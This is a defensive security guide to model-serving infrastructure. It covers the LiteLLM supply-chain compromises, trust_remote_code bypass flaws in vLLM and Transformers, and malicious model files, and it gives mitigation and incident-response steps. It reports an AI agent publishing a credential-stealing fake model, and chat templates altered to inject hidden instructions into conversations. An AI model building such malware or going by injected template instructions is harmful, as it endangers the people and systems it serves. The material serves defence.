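Isolation is the quickest remedy and takes a day or so. The operator should restrict TorchServe's five ports to the machines that need them and limit the addresses from which it can load models, because the default allows any address. TorchServe also requires an access token by default, but PyTorch's own quick-start commands for language models turn this off, so anyone who copied them should check that it is on. Isolation reduces the number of people who can attack, but anyone allowed to send requests could still exploit a flaw in the code that reads them. PyTorch warns that running TorchServe in a container doesn't guarantee isolation if the operator loads an untrusted model archive, because TorchServe runs the Python code inside the archive.

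Some vendors will supply patches for a fee or as part of a hosting service. SGLang's documentation, for example, points to security-patched containers from AWS. The operator then depends on the vendor's timetable. Before signing, the operator should ask whether the vendor repairs the abandoned program itself or only the operating system and libraries around it. This support also ends eventually. In February 2026, AWS extended its patches for the PyTorch 2.6 inference containers until June.

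Maintaining a fork, an independent copy of the code, is a permanent commitment. Somebody has to follow the advisories for every dependency, repair code they didn't write, and build and test each release. Scanners may also fail to recognise the copy under its new name. DeepInfra had the engineers and the motive to do this work because running models is its business, but the insurer has neither. The insurer could use somebody else's fork, but it would need to check that fork's upkeep as carefully as it should have checked the original's.

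For most operators that leaves migration, which takes more work at the start but removes the problem. Spheron says that migrating a server with one graphics processor takes under 30 minutes, most of it spent downloading. Starting the new server may be that quick, but testing it will take the insurer days or weeks.

### Migrating in order

The steps below use a move from TGI to vLLM as the example.

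1. Save the launch command, the image version, the hashes of the model files and a sample of real requests with their answers. Find every application that calls the server.
2. Isolate the old server for as long as the work lasts.
3. Check the upkeep and the security record of the replacement before choosing it.
4. Check the format of the weights. Spheron notes that weights compressed with a method called EETQ work only in TGI, so the operator has to compress the full-precision originals again by another method.
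5. Translate the settings one at a time and look for limits that disappear. TGI has one limit for the prompt and another for prompt and answer together, while vLLM has a single limit for both. In Spheron's example, a server that refused prompts above 4,096 tokens ends up accepting prompts almost twice as long. A gateway can restore the old limit.
6. Review the security of any command copied from a guide. Spheron's commands fetch whichever image is newest, accept connections on every network address, and let the container share memory with other programs on the host. Spheron calls the sharing essential, but vLLM's own instructions also allow a larger private block of memory.
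7. Run both servers on the saved requests and compare speed and answers, which can differ even though the weights are the same.
8. Send a small share of the traffic to the new server, then the rest. Keep the old one switched off but ready to restart for a fixed period.
9. Delete the old image, revoke its keys and correct the inventory.

Leaving TorchServe is usually harder. Its model archives contain custom Python code that prepares each request, and someone has to rewrite that code for the new server. If the model classifies photographs or predicts prices, vLLM cannot replace TorchServe, so the operator may need a general-purpose server such as NVIDIA's Triton.

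### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is making it a legal duty for companies that sell software, or devices containing software, to check whether the components are maintained. The Act covers products that a company supplies on the EU market in the course of business, which includes claims software sold with vLLM inside but not an assistant that an insurer runs for its own staff. If the insurer gives customers a phone app that depends on its model server, the server may count as part of the product, and the insurer should take legal advice.

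Makers must exercise due diligence over the components they build in, including free open-source ones. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether vulnerability databases list flaws in it. TorchServe shows that checking the databases can be of little use without also checking for regular updates. A maker that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product, and share the code for any fix it writes. It must also draw up a bill of materials covering at least the direct dependencies.

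These duties last for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. A company that puts TorchServe into a product in 2028 could therefore have to make its own repairs to TorchServe until 2033.

The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duties on components and support periods apply from 11 December 2027. These dates are from the Regulation as adopted, and makers should check the current consolidated text because the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's incident-reporting rules in November 2025.

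The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation probably fits this description for vLLM. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, as far as it takes part in development, report actively exploited flaws. The authorities cannot fine a steward for failing to meet these duties. An individual who publishes a small library in their spare time, such as the HTTP library inside llama-server, is not a steward and has none of these duties. The Act doesn't oblige a steward to keep a project going, so a steward could still publish a notice like TorchServe's.

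## Installing packages and container images safely

When the insurer installs its chosen components, whoever controls the downloaded files controls what its servers run. Attackers published malicious releases of the LiteLLM gateway in March and again in October 2026, by different routes. Between the two attacks, LiteLLM added most of the defences that security specialists recommend, so the two cases show fairly well what each defence can do.

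### What happens during an installation

When a developer asks pip to install LiteLLM without naming a version, pip normally picks the newest release on PyPI that is compatible with the other packages. It does the same for every dependency, including transitive ones. PyPI usually offers a release as both a wheel and a source distribution. A wheel is a prebuilt archive whose files pip copies into site-packages, the folder where Python looks for installed packages. A source distribution contains source code, and pip has to run the project's build instructions to turn it into a wheel, so an attacker's code can run during installation.

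Code in a wheel runs after installation, often when a program imports the package. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a version of mistralai, Mistral AI's Python package, with malware that ran on import. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads that package. But Python also has start-up hooks. Each time it starts, it executes the lines that begin with "import" in any .pth file in site-packages, and it runs sitecustomize.py if that file exists. A malicious package that uses these hooks can run whenever any Python program, including pip, starts in that environment.

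An operator requests a container image by giving a repository name and a tag, such as "latest". The registry returns the digest of the image the tag currently points to, a cryptographic hash that identifies one exact image. Anyone who can write to the repository can usually point the tag at a different image. By default, Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines, checks the registry again each time it starts a container whose image is tagged "latest". An ordinary restart can therefore install an image that the operator did not choose.

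An attacker's code can enter at several points:

- **Stolen credentials.** Anyone with a maintainer's upload token can publish a release under the package's real name.
- **An altered build.** The public source code stays clean, but the automated build adds something to it. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, so that official releases mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.
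- **A lookalike name.** A user mistypes a name, or the installer finds the right name in the wrong registry. In December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test builds received a malicious package from PyPI because it had the same name as one in PyTorch's own index.
- **A moved tag.** The operator's settings stay the same, but the tag now points to the attacker's image.

### How an attacker took over LiteLLM's release pipeline

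*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's own account of the October attack. It replaces the company's earlier updates, which suggested that the attacker found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Some early news coverage repeats that earlier explanation.

On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing a master key was committed to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The key gave access to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool through which AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit was not enough, because someone may already have copied the key, and GitHub can still show an overwritten commit to anyone who knows its identifier.

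The attacker used the key 136 days later, on 10 October, to get into the platform and take the GitHub token the platform used to propose changes. Proposing changes requires few permissions, but LiteLLM's staff had configured the platform with a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation, so the attacker could act as owner in every repository. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user passes two-factor authentication and does not ask for a second factor again before sensitive actions.

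That evening, between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, the attacker added commits to temporary branches that made LiteLLM's automated workflows send out the secrets they held. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

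The attacker then tried to alter LiteLLM's release repository through the normal process of proposing a change and having it approved. The repository's strict approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attacker redirected the release pipeline from the genuine source repository, "BerriAI/litellm", to a lookalike, "Berri-AI/litellm".

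The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an engineer had to start each LiteLLM release, and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

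Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39:51 UTC, and the altered container images followed at 11:46:56. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff became aware of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the release at 13:23. Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, took longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to it. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the incident, gives the times for each registry:

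| Registry | What was affected | Available for about |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Docker Hub | The tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | The same four tags, on three images | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Whether an unpinned installation received the malware depended on the time of day. An office in London that rebuilt its server at 2 a.m. did not receive it, but a developer there who rebuilt an image at 1:30 p.m. did. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

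The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The figure includes copies fetched by mirrors and automated builds, so it isn't the number of infected machines. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

### What the malware did

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) explains that the altered release put three extra files into site-packages. A 12-byte .pth file only loaded the second file, which stole credentials. The third file, sitecustomize.py, installed a backdoor. The stealer and the backdoor both ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

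The stealer collected SSH keys, browser passwords, cloud credentials, tokens for AI coding tools and the environment variables of every process it could read. Many servers keep their secrets in environment variables. If the machine had access to a LiteLLM gateway's database, the stealer also copied all the model-provider keys stored there. It encrypted everything and sent it to a domain, registered on 13 October, that differed from LiteLLM's own only in its ending. A company that recorded its network traffic can see that data left but cannot decrypt it.

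The backdoor ran on Linux and macOS, while the stealer also worked on Windows. Every hour, the backdoor looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code that server supplied. If a team replaced its keys while the backdoor was still running, the stealer could take the new ones within the hour.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon Web Services logins to see which AI models the accounts could use.

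### The March compromise

According to HackerNoon, a technology site, a group known as TeamPCP began its campaign on 19 March by moving the version tags of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, to malicious code. LiteLLM used Trivy in its own pipeline, and through it the attackers obtained LiteLLM's token for uploading to PyPI, as described in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). They then published malicious packages directly, without touching LiteLLM's build. The same campaign hit telnyx, another Python package. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy by hash, its pipeline would have kept running the genuine scanner.

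The malicious versions were 1.82.7, which appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8, which appeared at 10:52. Version 1.82.8 also used a .pth file. This was a mistake by the attackers, because the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, a research company, whose staff then investigated.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, put it at about 40 minutes, but the security company Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. A check of old installation logs should cover installations up to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions.

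The March attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, because the image used pinned packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, however, the official images were malicious. Australian police have since charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, but the October attacker is still unidentified.

### Which defences would have worked

The table assumes the defence was already in place on the day of each attack. The first four rows concern the operator, and the last three concern LiteLLM.

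| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pins or hashes for every package | Yes | Yes |
| Image digests | Not needed, as official images were clean | Yes |
| Internal mirror with approved versions only | Yes | Yes |
| Checking signatures or build attestations | Yes, if LiteLLM had issued them for its packages | Almost certainly not |
| Trusted publishing | Probably | No |
| Narrowly scoped tokens | No | Probably |
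| Approval by a physical device | No | Delay at most |

An exact pin to version 1.106.2 would have protected an operator in October, because pip would not have installed the new release. Transitive dependencies have to be pinned as well, which a lock file does. A team may run an application that depends on LiteLLM without knowing it, and if it pins only the application, pip can still install the newest LiteLLM.

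Automatic updates can undermine pinning. Many teams use a program that updates the pin for each new release and runs the tests. If such a program had picked up 1.107.0 at noon, the test machine would have installed the malware and exposed its secrets, even if a person later rejected the change. Test machines should therefore hold as few secrets as possible. Waiting a few days before accepting any new release would also have kept this one out.

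Adding hashes to pinned versions protects against less than people often expect, because PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file with a different one of the same name. A pin to an old version therefore normally installs the same file each time. A hash covers the remaining cases, such as a compromised mirror or an extra file that an attacker adds to an existing version. pip's hash-checking mode also refuses to install any package, including transitive dependencies, that lacks an exact version and a hash. But a team that recorded the hash of version 1.107.0 on the afternoon of 21 October would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later check would have passed.

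For container images, digests make much more difference, because tags can be reassigned to different images. LiteLLM had made its version tags on Docker Hub unchangeable after March, according to Park. This protected the tags of older versions, but v1.107.0 was new, and tags such as "latest" have to be reassigned to be useful. An operator who specified an image by the digest of an earlier release would have kept running that release. Because people can't tell the version from a digest, it helps to write the version next to it.

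An internal mirror is a company's own server for packages and images. It would have stopped the October release only if somebody had to approve each new version. Many mirrors fetch whatever a developer asks for and keep a copy. Such a mirror would have delivered the malware, and could have kept delivering it for weeks after PyPI removed it.

The insurer can also limit what the malware can do once installed. Its gateway needs to contact a few model providers and hardly anything else. A firewall that blocks all other outgoing connections would have stopped the stealer from reaching the attacker's domain. Restricting each key to one task, with a spending limit where the provider offers one, reduces the loss if a key leaks.

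### What a valid signature proves

LiteLLM signs its container images with Cosign, a free tool. The release pipeline uses a private key to compute a signature from each image's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the image is the one the pipeline signed.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built the attacker's images from the source it was given and signed them, so the attacker did not have to forge a signature. Anyone who checked the signature would have seen it pass. A signature check confirms who signed an image, but it can't show whether the image was built from clean source code.

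A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built, usually including the repository, commit and workflow that produced it. In October, the workflow belonged to LiteLLM's genuine release repository but fetched its source code from somewhere else, so an attestation that named only the workflow would have looked normal. One that listed every source used in the build would have included "Berri-AI/litellm". An automatic rule that accepts only the exact expected name would have rejected it, but a person could easily have missed the hyphen.

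LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has used keyless signing, in which the pipeline receives a certificate valid for a few minutes each time it signs, so there is no stored key to steal. The verification command in the current release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), requires the signature to come from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. However, the October attacker controlled that repository, so the malicious images would probably have passed this check too.

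Signatures are still worth checking, because they expose files that did not come from the pipeline. The attackers uploaded the March packages directly with a stolen token. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations at the time and users had required them, the missing attestations would have exposed those packages.

Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the problem in both cases. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, treats the March attack as a mismatch between the two. Singh made the comparison for the October release and found several oddities. The source code tagged v1.107.0 listed its version as 1.108.0. The published source archive instead matched a later commit, except for five edited files. One of those files had an extra line in its build settings that did not appear in any public commit.

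The comparison is hard to automate, though, because legitimate packages also differ from their source. Four of those five edits appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases too. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged the clean version 1.106.2, and operators would soon have learned to ignore its alerts. For most teams, it is more realistic to leave the comparison to security companies and install a release only after those companies have had time to check it.

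### What LiteLLM could have prevented

Revoking the master key in May would have closed the route the attacker took, at almost no cost and with no new technology. The insurer should treat any key that has been public, even for a minute, as stolen, and record who revoked it and when.

A narrowly scoped GitHub token would probably have stopped the attack at the next step. If the agent platform's token could only propose changes to one repository, and could not edit workflows or settings, the attacker could have proposed malicious code, but an engineer would still have had to accept it. The attack might still have continued if the repository ran automated tests on every proposed change. An attacker can use a proposal to steal any secrets those tests can access, so those secrets need narrow limits too.

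With trusted publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from one named workflow and gives it a short-lived token each time, so the project has no permanent upload token to steal. This would have removed the token that the attackers used in March, although attackers with enough control of the pipeline might have found another way to publish. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing afterwards. Trusted publishing made no difference in October, because the upload came from the named workflow.

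If LiteLLM had kept the physical-device rule, two stolen tokens would not have been enough to publish a release. But Wang points out that the attacker also had the owner's token and could have used it to relax or remove the rule. He believes the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left more conspicuous traces in the audit log. The device would therefore have slowed the attack and made it easier to notice if somebody was watching the log. A device protects better if the owner of the GitHub account cannot switch it off, for example if it holds its own signing key and users refuse any release without that signature.

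### If a team has installed a malicious release

These steps use the October release as the example, and most of them apply to any malware that steals credentials.

1. **Find the affected machines without starting Python.** Even the command that lists installed packages would run the malware. Search the disks for a folder called "litellm-1.107.0.dist-info" instead, and compare the digests of container images with the ones that LiteLLM has published. Include laptops, test machines and applications that install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. Build logs from the hours of exposure show machines that no longer exist but had secrets when they did.

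2. **Disconnect those machines from the network.** This stops the hourly theft. Copy the disks before changing anything if the company may need evidence later.

3. **Revoke every secret the machines could reach, working from a clean computer.** Begin with credentials that can create other credentials or publish software, such as cloud administrator keys and GitHub tokens. Then do the model providers' keys in the gateway's database, the SSH keys and the database passwords. Creating a new key does not always disable the old one, so confirm that the old one no longer works.

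4. **Rebuild the machines from an image made before the attack.** The backdoor could download any program, so deleting the known files may leave something behind. If a rebuild has to wait, delete the three malicious files by hand before using pip, and only then install a clean version. Put the new keys on a machine only after this step.

5. **Delete stored copies.** Look in pip's cache, the internal mirror, the company's container registry and the caches of the automated build. Otherwise the next build may install the same release again.

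6. **Check what the stolen keys did.** Search the cloud and GitHub logs from the time of installation for new accounts, unfamiliar workflow runs, changed settings and unexpected use of AI models. The October attacker deleted some run records in GitHub, so a gap in the records also needs an explanation. If the company publishes software of its own, compare its recent releases with their source code.

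7. **Find out whom the company has to inform.** If an affected machine handled claimants' documents, the insurer may have to report a personal data breach. EU law generally allows 72 hours from the moment a company becomes aware of one.

8. **Keep watching the accounts for months.** In August 2026, G DATA (2026), a security company, warned that criminals may use stolen credentials only after a delay. The names of companies affected by the March attack had only just become known, five months after it happened.

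## Loading model files from outside

Once the insurer has a clean copy of vLLM, it needs a model, which it will probably download from Hugging Face. An attacker can use the downloaded files to compromise the machine that loads them in two ways. The repository may contain program code that the runtime has been allowed to run, or the files may contain only data, malformed so that it breaks the program reading it. The insurer can refuse to run the code, but it has to load the weights, which are data. Its safety then depends on how carefully somebody wrote the program that reads them, and on what an attacker could reach by taking that program over.

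### Code that comes with a model

A configuration file is enough to describe a model built from standard parts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that developers who invent, for example, a new way of tracking word order have to publish Python code with the weights, or every user would have to write that code again. The study examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models at the time, so most models seem not to need custom code.

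In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a setting called trust_remote_code controls whether loading a model may run the Python files in its repository. It is off by default, and vLLM has a setting of the same name. With the setting on, the code runs on the user's machine with the same permissions as the program that loads the model. On the insurer's server, the code could read claimants' documents and any access keys stored there.

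Turning the setting on means trusting more than the model's original developers. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who republish a well-known model with altered code, take over a reputable developer's account, or tamper with a stored copy on its way to the user. They also reviewed about 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running a repository's code implies.

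Criminals use this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which reports research by the security company JFrog, describes a fake "tuned" Llama model that an AI agent published on 24 November 2026. The model's Python files were written to steal credentials from anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code on. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The only known theft was of keys from the agent's own machine, which ran the code 14 seconds after the upload.

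### Repeated failures in vLLM

An operator who leaves trust_remote_code off expects no code from a model repository to run. Between December 2025 and June 2026, vLLM's maintainers disclosed four flaws that violated this expectation or a closely related one.

*CVE-2025-66448*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the earliest. A model's configuration file can name the Python class that should handle part of the model. vLLM's code for one family of NVIDIA vision models fetched the named class and ran it without checking the setting. According to the project's advisory in Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, the class could even be in a different repository, so a user could have read every file in the repository they had chosen and found no malicious code.

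Version 0.11.1 fixed that path, but vLLM also looked up such classes when determining which kind of model to load, again without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 as affected. The code ran while the server was starting, before it handled any requests, so restricting who could send requests didn't help. Downloading the model first didn't help either, because the flaw also affected models loaded from a local folder.

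vLLM's files for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models still loaded a component through Transformers with trust_remote_code always set to "true", whatever the operator had chosen. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that this flaw, CVE-2026-27893, remained after both earlier fixes because the files were on "different code paths". vLLM 0.18.0 fixed it in March 2026.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), published two months later, almost certainly describes the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893. It lists the same two files, hard-coded value and two incomplete fixes. The only version it lists, 0.14.1, is within the earlier record's affected range. But neither record refers to the other, and the later one gives no fixed version. It also classifies the mistake as path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside a permitted folder. A scanner may therefore count one flaw twice, or keep warning about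 CVE-2026-4944 after the operator has installed 0.18.0.

The flaw published in June, CVE-2026-41523, concerned a different check. Some configuration files name an activation function, a small mathematical step inside the model. vLLM was supposed to accept only functions from one part of PyTorch, but it enforced this with an assert statement, which programmers normally use to catch their own mistakes during testing. Python skips assert statements when it runs in optimised mode, so vLLM would then import whatever the file named.

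According to the advisory in Corgea's *vLLM*, a server was at risk only if its operator ran Python in optimised mode and loaded a malicious cross-encoder, a type of model that scores pairs of texts, often for search. The insurer's chat assistant wouldn't normally load such a model. NVD lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.22.0. The advisory recommends replacing the assert with an ordinary condition that raises an error, which Python keeps even in optimised mode.

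| CVE | Published | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | One model family's configuration code did not consult the setting | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | The search for the model's class did not consult the setting | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | March 2026 | Two model files always passed "true" | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944 | May 2026 | Evidently the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893 | None given; evidently 0.18.0 |
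| CVE-2026-41523 | June 2026 | A check disappeared in optimised mode | 0.22.0 |

An operator who upgraded to 0.11.1 in December fixed the only flaw then public but still had all the others. Each piece of vLLM's loading code had to apply the setting separately, so fixing one piece did not fix the rest, and anyone adding support for a new model could make the same mistake again.

### Similar flaws in other libraries

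Hugging Face's own Transformers library has had the same problem. In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker's code run during a routine model load, even with trust_remote_code off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, to three design decisions. The library copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its internal settings. One of those settings could name a repository of fast attention routines. The library then downloaded that repository and ran its code without prompting the user.

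The developers had foreseen part of this, so the library discarded the public version of the setting when it read a configuration file. But it kept the internal version, which was the one that mattered. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional "kernels" package was installed.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. Far fewer machines were at risk, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that machines with the package are unusually valuable, since people install it to run models on graphics processors.

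Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, three months before the disclosure, but the release notes barely mentioned it. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. An operator who read only security announcements wouldn't have known to upgrade.

Two other Transformers flaws involve the trust_remote_code setting. In version 5.2.0, the code for loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures, took the setting's value from the untrusted configuration file, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, CVE-2026-80047, in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. One function saves a repository's Python file to disk before asking the user for permission to run it. If the user refuses, the file doesn't run, but it stays in the cache,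 where a later load that the user trusts might use it. As of 1 September 2026, CERT/CC knew of no patch and recommended inspecting or clearing the cache.

The ONNX project's onnx.hub.load function shows a warning and asks for confirmation before it downloads a model from an unofficial source. Setting "silent=True" turns off both, though the name suggests that it only tidies up the output. The NVD entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-28500, covers versions up to 1.20.1 and listed no patch when it appeared in March 2026. The missing warning doesn't run any code by itself, and an attacker would need a second flaw, in how the software handles files, to steal them. The insurer should search its scripts for the parameter, especially in automated jobs, where people are most likely to use it.

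### A design that would end the series

Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image-generating models, has a safeguard against custom code. This is part of the solution, but *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it could be bypassed. The library checked a model's configuration in one request to the Hugging Face website and fetched the code in another. If the second request returned code that the first hadn't revealed, the code ran unchecked. The security company Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. The owner of a popular repository could switch to a malicious configuration and quickly switch back, attacking anyone who was downloading the model for the first time at that moment. Another variant bypassed the check when the model was loaded from a local copy.

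Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. This is much better because even code that arrives by an unforeseen route must pass the check.

Moving the check would not have been enough for vLLM, because the NemotronVL and Kimi files would have passed "true" to it. The loading step also has to read the operator's choice from a single place that neither the model's files nor the runtime's other code can override. Where a configuration file names a component, the runtime should look up the name in a fixed table of components it already contains. vLLM instead had a function that imported anything by name without any checks of its own, and about 20 places in the code called it. The advisory for CVE-2026-41523 warns that any of these calls could create another vulnerability if it passes untrusted text to the function.

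Until runtimes work this way, operators can get most of the benefit by making sure the runtime has no outside code to run. If the model folder contains no Python files and the server can't reach Hugging Face, little outside code can run even if a check fails. A configuration file could still name code already installed on the machine, which is one reason to keep unnecessary packages off the server.

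### Data that breaks the program reading it

The heap is the memory from which a program allocates blocks while it runs. Suppose a program allocates a block for 1,000 numbers, then copies in a list of 5,000 from a file without checking its length. The last 4,000 numbers overwrite whatever is next in memory, which is called a heap overflow. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra numbers carefully may overwrite a value that determines what the program does next, and so make it run the attacker's code. Python checks such lengths automatically, but C and C++, which are used for much of the fast code in inference runtimes, generally leave the check to the programmer.

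NVIDIA's TensorRT, which prepares models to run quickly on the company's graphics processors, had a flaw of this kind in the code that reads ONNX files. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), it copied data from the file into a fixed-length block of memory without properly checking the data's length. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 15 April 2026 and made it public on 24 August. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026), which it published the same day, describes a flaw in how TensorRT reads Slice, an operation that extracts part of a block of numbers. A malicious file could make TensorRT write past the end of an array.

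The attacker gains the permissions of the program that reads the file. The file contains no Python code, so trust_remote_code makes no difference. The attack works only if the malicious file is opened, but if the insurer had a system that automatically converted every model its data scientists uploaded, TensorRT would open each file before anyone had looked at it.

NVIDIA has released an update. The same NVIDIA bulletin covers CVE-2026-24268, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24268* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24268* (2026) gives this heap overflow a score of 7.8 and lists versions before 11.0 as affected. It may be the overflow in the ONNX reader or a separate one. Either way, the insurer should check its version against the bulletin rather than rely on a search for one CVE number.

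### What safetensors guarantees

A safetensors file cannot name a function for the loading program to call. The program reads a header in JSON, checks that the sizes and positions listed there fit the file, and copies the numbers. The format's rules keep those checks simple by, for example, forbidding overlaps or gaps between blocks of numbers. Hugging Face wrote the standard reader in Rust, a language that normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside its blocks of memory. In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the reader and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

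That guarantee applies to the format, but other programs read the files with their own code. C++ code that uses the sizes in the header without checking them could overflow, just as TensorRT did. Other data formats carry the same risk. A flaw in how Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, reads GGUF files could expose the contents of the server's memory, and ONNX Runtime has to read untrusted files safely even inside a web page.

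Safetensors also covers only the weights. An attacker could exploit the vLLM flaws and CVE-2026-4372 through the configuration file, even if the weights were valid safetensors. JSON is also only data, but a program that imports whatever code a JSON file names recreates pickle's weakness.

Data files can also carry malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. About 226,000 held GGUF files, and the researcher found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Some of the files had a Windows program hidden after the last block of numbers, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. Loading such a file shouldn't start the program, so the attacker presumably needed another way to launch it.

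The researcher also found altered chat templates, the short scripts that format a conversation for a model. An altered template can add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the published weights. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, in the files that accompany the weights. Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan could only find what the researcher knew to look for.

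### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Many older models exist only as PyTorch files, which use pickle. For these, PyTorch has a safer loading mode, weights_only, that lets a file call only a short list of functions for rebuilding tables of numbers. Security guides recommended this mode for years, but a flaw later disclosed as CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code even with the mode on in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the mode the default.

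The failure of PyTorch's weights_only mode also affected software that relied on it. vLLM's developers had fixed a pickle flaw of their own, CVE-2025-24357, by turning the mode on, so their fix didn't work on servers with an older version of PyTorch.

Attacks on PyTorch's `weights_only` mode did not end with version 2.6.0. In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) described another attack that bypasses the mode. The paper calls it the first to do so, but CVE-2025-32434 came earlier. The mode is still worth using because it stops most malicious files. But it has to restrict a format that can call functions, and each mistake in the restrictions gives attackers a way in. Safetensors doesn't need these restrictions because the format can't call functions.

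### What scanners miss

Model scanners look for malicious files before anyone loads them. Hugging Face runs several on the models it hosts. Most scanners identify the functions a pickle file would call, without running the file, and check them against a list of forbidden or permitted names. Others load the file in an isolated environment and monitor its behavior, which takes more computing power and can miss code that runs only under particular conditions.

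Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners, and their most successful attack evaded them 63% of the time, although six of eight scanners in one comparison had caught a slightly older attack. The researchers designed their attacks to avoid detection, so the 63% rate shows what a determined attacker can do rather than how much real malware scanners miss.

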